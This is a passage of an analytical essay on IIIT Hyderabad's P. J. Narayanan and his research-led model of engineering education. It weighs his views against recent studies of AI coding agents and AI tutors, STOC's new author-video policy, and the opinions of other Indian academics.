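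Narayanan complains that some parents "fuss" about pay packages and the prestige of employers at the start. He is forgiving, attributing this to love and to anxiety at leaving their children, perhaps for the first time. The institute holds a session for parents alone, sometimes almost three hours long, to encourage them to value aims beyond a high salary or a place at a famous graduate school. By including graduate school, he makes clear that a research career is not automatically a good aim either.

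The director of IIT Hyderabad answers the same question in The Hans India's *You can’t build Viksit Bharat without innovation* ("Viksit Bharat" means a developed India), saying that graduates should create jobs instead of just looking for them. Narayanan's answer is more open. He includes students' families among those their skills should serve, which perhaps unintentionally makes salary part of the purpose again, at least where a family depends on the graduate's income.

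### Technological independence

Narayanan came closest to answering the question of "what" himself in his Independence Day address of August 2025, where he proposed a use for the skills and the science, though he did not mention the three questions. He began by noting that a few companies, nearly all from one country, control the software and hardware that banks, power systems and trains run on. Those companies could cut off cloud or AI services out of malice or on a government's orders, and he pointed to a firm that had recently lost its cloud services in the name of sanctions. He said India controls no operating system, database or compiler of its own.

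His remedy was to start from open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. He estimated that 50 professionals could produce an operating system this way in a few months. Whether they could depends on the system's size and on what he meant by having "every bit of the code" verified. The core of Linux alone has tens of millions of lines, so each person would have to check hundreds of thousands. A stripped-down system for a few kinds of machine would be much more manageable.

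Narayanan thought building the first version of an Indian operating system was easier than sustaining it. An operating system needs constant maintenance, which is worthwhile only if enough people use it. He therefore asked users to put up with a system "that is a little behind" while it improved, and spoke of years of planning and decades of execution. He also acknowledged that control now lies in the cloud and in data, even where the software is open. So an Indian operating system would remove only part of the dependence he described.

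Shukla has since taken up the cause, telling Tiwari in November 2025 that technological sovereignty, including operating systems, was the next major goal for the institute and for India. Students can help build an operating system, but they leave after four or five years, so maintaining it would require permanent staff. Those engineers would have attractive alternatives. Narayanan told Chakraborty, as a sign of the institute's success, that Microsoft, Google and Amazon employ many of its alumni. In the address, Narayanan said that India lacked only the will, and he did not discuss who would pay people to stay.

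## What fast progress in AI does to his argument

Narayanan formed his views on education at a time when a student who handed in a working program had either written it or copied it from somebody. Today an AI system can write the program, and sometimes do the research. He has said very little in public about what this means for teaching. His June 2023 article on IIIT Hyderabad's blog is the best guide to what he expected of AI.

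### What he expected of AI in 2023

In the article, Narayanan separates narrow tasks from general ones. AI systems could already beat people at chess and Go, and they were more useful the narrower the task, which made them "valuable assistants to humans". They did worse on general or ill-defined tasks and were weak at combining inferences from different situations. He gives the example of a robot that recognises every word of a fire announcement but does not run, because it does not understand what the words mean.

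He thought of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the common sense this robot lacks. He wrote that nobody was making a credible attempt to build it, and that large language models (LLMs) and their successors were "not even close to AGI". He reserved judgement on whether it would ever arrive.

His remark about students no longer needing to learn to write appears in his account of the reactions to ChatGPT's release, just before he mentions experts who saw "sparks of AGI" in GPT-4. He was describing the excitement, not advising students to stop writing.

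He worried more about misuse and unfairness than about machines taking over. Systems trained on real-world data can reproduce real-world bias, and he cited face recognition that works better on fair-skinned men than on dark-skinned women. Cameras that watch streets, offices and homes threaten privacy. A drug goes through years of trials before doctors may prescribe it, but a company can release an AI system to millions of people at once without any oversight. He complained that Indians hardly discussed these problems, although most of the AI systems they used came from the West.

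Narayanan did not connect any of this to the curriculum, but the two fit together. He describes research as unstructured problem solving, and in 2023 he thought AI was bad at ill-defined problems. If he was right, research training also protected students against automation.

### What has happened since

Coding agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved research problems that had been open for decades. One is the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. OpenAI released a proof in the autumn of 2026. The conjecture implies, on standard assumptions, that for many problems no fast algorithm can give better approximate answers than known methods do.

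Narayanan could still call a famous conjecture a narrow problem, because it is precisely stated. A day's software work is harder to call narrow, because it involves many small decisions that nobody has specified in advance. His premise that AI is weak on general tasks is therefore out of date, and so is the idea that unstructured work is safe from automation. His claim that AI is "not even close to AGI" is also hard to defend now, although whether today's systems count as AGI depends on the definition.

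His concerns about bias, privacy and oversight still apply as AI becomes more capable, and they matter more as people hand more decisions to it. He was also sensible to reserve judgement on whether AGI would come.

Narayanan does not seem to have revised his views on education in response to AI's progress. When EducationWorld asked him in 2025 how he was updating the curriculum, he pointed to research-led education and did not mention AI in teaching. The interview was short, though, and the magazine does not seem to have asked him directly what students should do when AI can do their assignments.

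### When an agent does the assignment

Suppose a student gives a programming assignment to a coding agent and submits a program that passes every test. The student has practised describing a task, and perhaps reviewing code, but may know little about how the program works.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested something close to this with 54 computing students at two American colleges. Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. They compared an agent that edited the student's files directly with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so that students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions, and spent up to 20 minutes adding features without the agent.

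Those with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately but understood their code much less. They did slightly better at adding features, but only because they had started from better code, and when Balepur and colleagues allowed for that, they did worse. With the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as that of stronger programmers, so a teacher marking the programs could not have told them apart. The agent used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, and a newer one would probably leave the student even less to do.

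Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar gap among first-year students in Sydney. They analysed 55 students who wrote three short programs in the language C, some with ChatGPT and others with ordinary web search:

| Measure | ChatGPT | Web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
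| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The two groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users had probably taken in less to begin with. The recall questions covered these particular tasks as well as general programming ideas, and a student can forget the details of an exercise and still become a better programmer. The results suggest that students may learn less from assignments when they use ChatGPT, but they do not show what happens over a whole degree.

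How students use AI seems to matter a great deal. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin had professional software engineers learn a new programming library. Those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz, but the AI users who engaged with the material tended to keep what they learned, while those who delegated the work lost it. In another experiment, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised scores on a test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student past about a tenth of the class. Most of the benefit went to people who asked for explanations. Participants in both experiments chose how to use the AI, so the more curious ones may simply have asked better questions.

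Narayanan could reply that programming is one of the current skills that people pick up easily once they have learned how to learn. But assignments also teach students to break a problem into parts and find out why something fails. IIIT Hyderabad's early workshops were meant to let students run into practical difficulties before a course explained the theory. If an AI agent handles those difficulties for them, there is much less reason to put the workshops first.

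The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) still wants students to write programs. In *Generative AI and the Curriculum*, part of the guidance for its 2023 model curriculum, ACM reasons that users remain responsible for checking AI-written code and must know how to program to do so. It expects teaching to move from syntax towards reading, testing and adapting code, and towards dividing large problems into smaller ones. Students would still need the same foundations, such as being able to judge whether an algorithm proposed by AI saves memory only by taking more time.

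The guidance dates from when AI could write "simple programs". Agents now test and correct much of their own work, so routine checking is a weaker reason to learn programming than it was. Somebody still has to decide what the program should do and whether the tests check for that. *Computer Science Curricula CS2023 Revisited in Light of Generative AI* (Kumar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2026) returned to the subject at an ACM education conference that February, but it is a two-page contribution, not a new curriculum.

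### When an agent does the research

Research raises a harder problem for Narayanan, because he values it for what it does to the student. An undergraduate who only typed an open problem into an AI system and received a correct proof would learn little beyond the fact that the problem has a solution. They would not have explored anything, or got stuck and found a way out.

They could still learn a lot from the proof afterwards. In his blog post *Podcast about the Topic*, Scott Aaronson describes how Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, studied OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with Khot and other colleagues, helped by an AI model, and then gave two whiteboard talks on it. She evidently understands the result even though she did not produce it, and the reverse could also happen. But she was already an expert in the field, and an undergraduate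 would need much more help. Studying a finished proof also gives less practice in finding one.

The same separation between results and understanding has become a problem at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. The organisers therefore required a video with every paper for the 2027 conference. *Author Video Instructions* asks at least one author to appear on screen and explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties, usually for 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves. Reviewers still mainly judge the paper, but they may reject it for a poor talk alone.

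A university could adapt the same rule for student projects. Only one author has to speak in a STOC video, so the others need not understand the work. Viewers also cannot ask questions of a recorded speaker, and a student could rehearse a script. The thesis defence at the end of IIIT Hyderabad's master's by research is a better test, because examiners can ask what would happen if an assumption failed. Ordinary BTech students do not write a thesis, so they would need a shorter version of the defence.

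One experiment suggests that ordinary courses, too, can grade students on discussion instead of written homework. *What's Old Is New* (2026) describes a ten-week probability course in which one group of students still handed in homework, but their grade for that part of the course came entirely from small-group tutorials. The other group was graded on the homework itself. The tutorial group learned more, as measured by the same in-class exams. Some of the benefit may have come from extra time, since the other students could skip their weekly sections. Tutorials also need many teachers, and IIIT Hyderabad could probably staff them more easily than most Indian colleges.

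Narayanan's claim that research teaches people to find solutions by themselves now holds only for students who do a good part of the research. The papers with undergraduate co-authors that he cited in 2018 are now weaker evidence that students have learned this skill. His appeal to employers also needs more support. Companies may still value people who can solve unstructured problems, but they can now get some of that work from an AI system. They may have more need for graduates who can choose the right problem and recognise a bad answer. Research can teach both skills if supervisors leave some of those decisions to students.

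AI could also make his kind of education easier to spread. The ACM expects it to help more students, at all levels of ability, do research by explaining earlier work, building systems for experiments and helping to interpret results. That would be useful at a college with few researchers on staff. Students would still need a teacher who can tell whether they understand the project, but that teacher might not need a large laboratory.

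### Trials of AI tutors

AI can also teach students, and large trials of this have had mixed results. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (October 2026), Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. They grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which instructors in each group would offer an AI tutor. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had selected.

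Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29, with weaker statistical support. Access also lowered participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes by 0.90 standard deviations, so the lower grades may partly reflect missed coursework, not only weaker knowledge. About 74 percent of students' requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1 percent were for feedback on their own work. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

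Google DeepMind reported a better result from Sierra Leone in June 2026. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Half the classes in each school and grade used Gemini for about half their lessons over eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs, while teachers set the goals and led a discussion afterwards. Gemini's messages were mostly questions, and only about 2 percent gave direct solutions.

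Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to take a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or quite large. Pupils who were already strong in mathematics gained most. Ghahramani (2026) acknowledges this as a problem in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the examinations.

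The trials differ in almost everything, including the students' age, the AI model and the subject, so we can't safely attribute their different results to teachers alone. Another university trial does suggest that teachers matter. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors in applied science and mathematics courses designed their own AI tools, such as practice tutors and simulated business meetings. The trial involved 7,200 students. Scores on examinations without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 in the analysis of whole classes.

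Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to design tools for their own classes. The Maryland instructors also had some freedom, since they chose the tutor's materials and whether it taught directly or tutored. So how much control instructors have, and what kind, may matter more than whether they have any. The 19-university trial was too small to show which of its tools worked.

The trials in Maryland and Sierra Leone give Narayanan a reason to be careful about giving undergraduates an AI tutor and expecting them to learn independently. They don't test his curriculum, because both added AI to ordinary courses and neither compared students who did research with students who did not.

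### Other views in India

Laxmidhar Behera, the director of IIT Mandi, was closest to Narayanan's 2023 view of AI. In a March 2024 interview in ThePrint, *Core engineering disciplines cannot be replaced by AI, curriculum revamp not needed*, he called ChatGPT "as dumb as possible" and said there was no need to change the curriculum completely. One of his reasons was that AI could not do research, which is no longer true. He also argued that engineers who design a tall building in an earthquake zone need to understand structures whatever software they use, and this reason has held up better.

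Raj Reddy, the founding chairman of IIIT Hyderabad and a Turing Award winner, wants much larger changes. In an address to the institute's faculty, reported in IIIT Hyderabad's *Einstein in Your Pocket*, he described AI as a student's constant companion. He thought teachers could already cut lecture content by half, perhaps giving one lecture a week instead of three. Students would spend the time learning by doing, with an AI tutor to follow their progress, and working in groups. He would also allow AI in examinations and test whether students can find the errors in its answers. He said people still need to learn so that they can "validate the answer you're getting."

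That is a good reason to teach fundamentals, and research gives students practice in checking claims. Reddy's plan for lectures is riskier. In Maryland, students with a tutor did less of their other coursework, even though the tutor had not replaced lectures. Teachers who cut their lectures would need to make sure that students spent the saved time practicing.

Sandeep Shukla takes a position between Behera's and Reddy's. Soon after becoming director, he said in Analytics Insight's *India’s Education Legacy in the AI Era* that AI would automate small programming tasks and scripts, so "our teaching, our projects, homework" had to change. He did not think an AI tutor could replace an experienced teacher, whose stories make learning enjoyable. He gave few details of the changes but said the institute's planned centre for educational technology would work on teaching methods as well as software.

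Prathosh AP, an assistant professor at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, has asked whether colleges and lectures would have any point. A talk he gave in class, in response to his students' questions, spread widely online, and *‘A civilisational crisis’* (Aravind, 2026) introduces a video conversation with him and three of those students. Prathosh asks what "moat", or protection from being replaced, people have if efficiency is the only goal and AI is more efficient. Narayanan's question about what students should do with their skills is part of an answer, since it makes education about more than efficiency, but it doesn't address how they would earn a living.

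By 2026, Indian academics were openly arguing about AI and education. But their debate over lectures and jobs does not make up for the lack of discussion about bias, privacy and oversight that Narayanan complained of in 2023.

### Teaching people who already work

If AI changes technical work every few years, graduates will need more teaching after their degree, however well it prepares them to learn alone. Narayanan's institute had provided some such teaching long before ChatGPT. According to figures he gave Chakraborty, roughly 200 of Hyderabad's IT professionals have taken courses there each year since 2005, less than half the number of students who graduate annually.

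The institute runs partly online executive courses and two-day programmes for company leaders. Narayanan said it planned to expand its online teaching significantly. Shukla wants online degrees to reach the larger audience that a small campus cannot. He told Analytics Insight that 90 percent of India's engineering graduates are inadequately trained.

Short courses can introduce working engineers to new tools, but two days or even a semester gives them little of the long practice that Narayanan expects research to provide. Engineers may also have more reason than students to let AI do the exercises, because they have jobs to do. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who scored lower after learning with AI were professional engineers.
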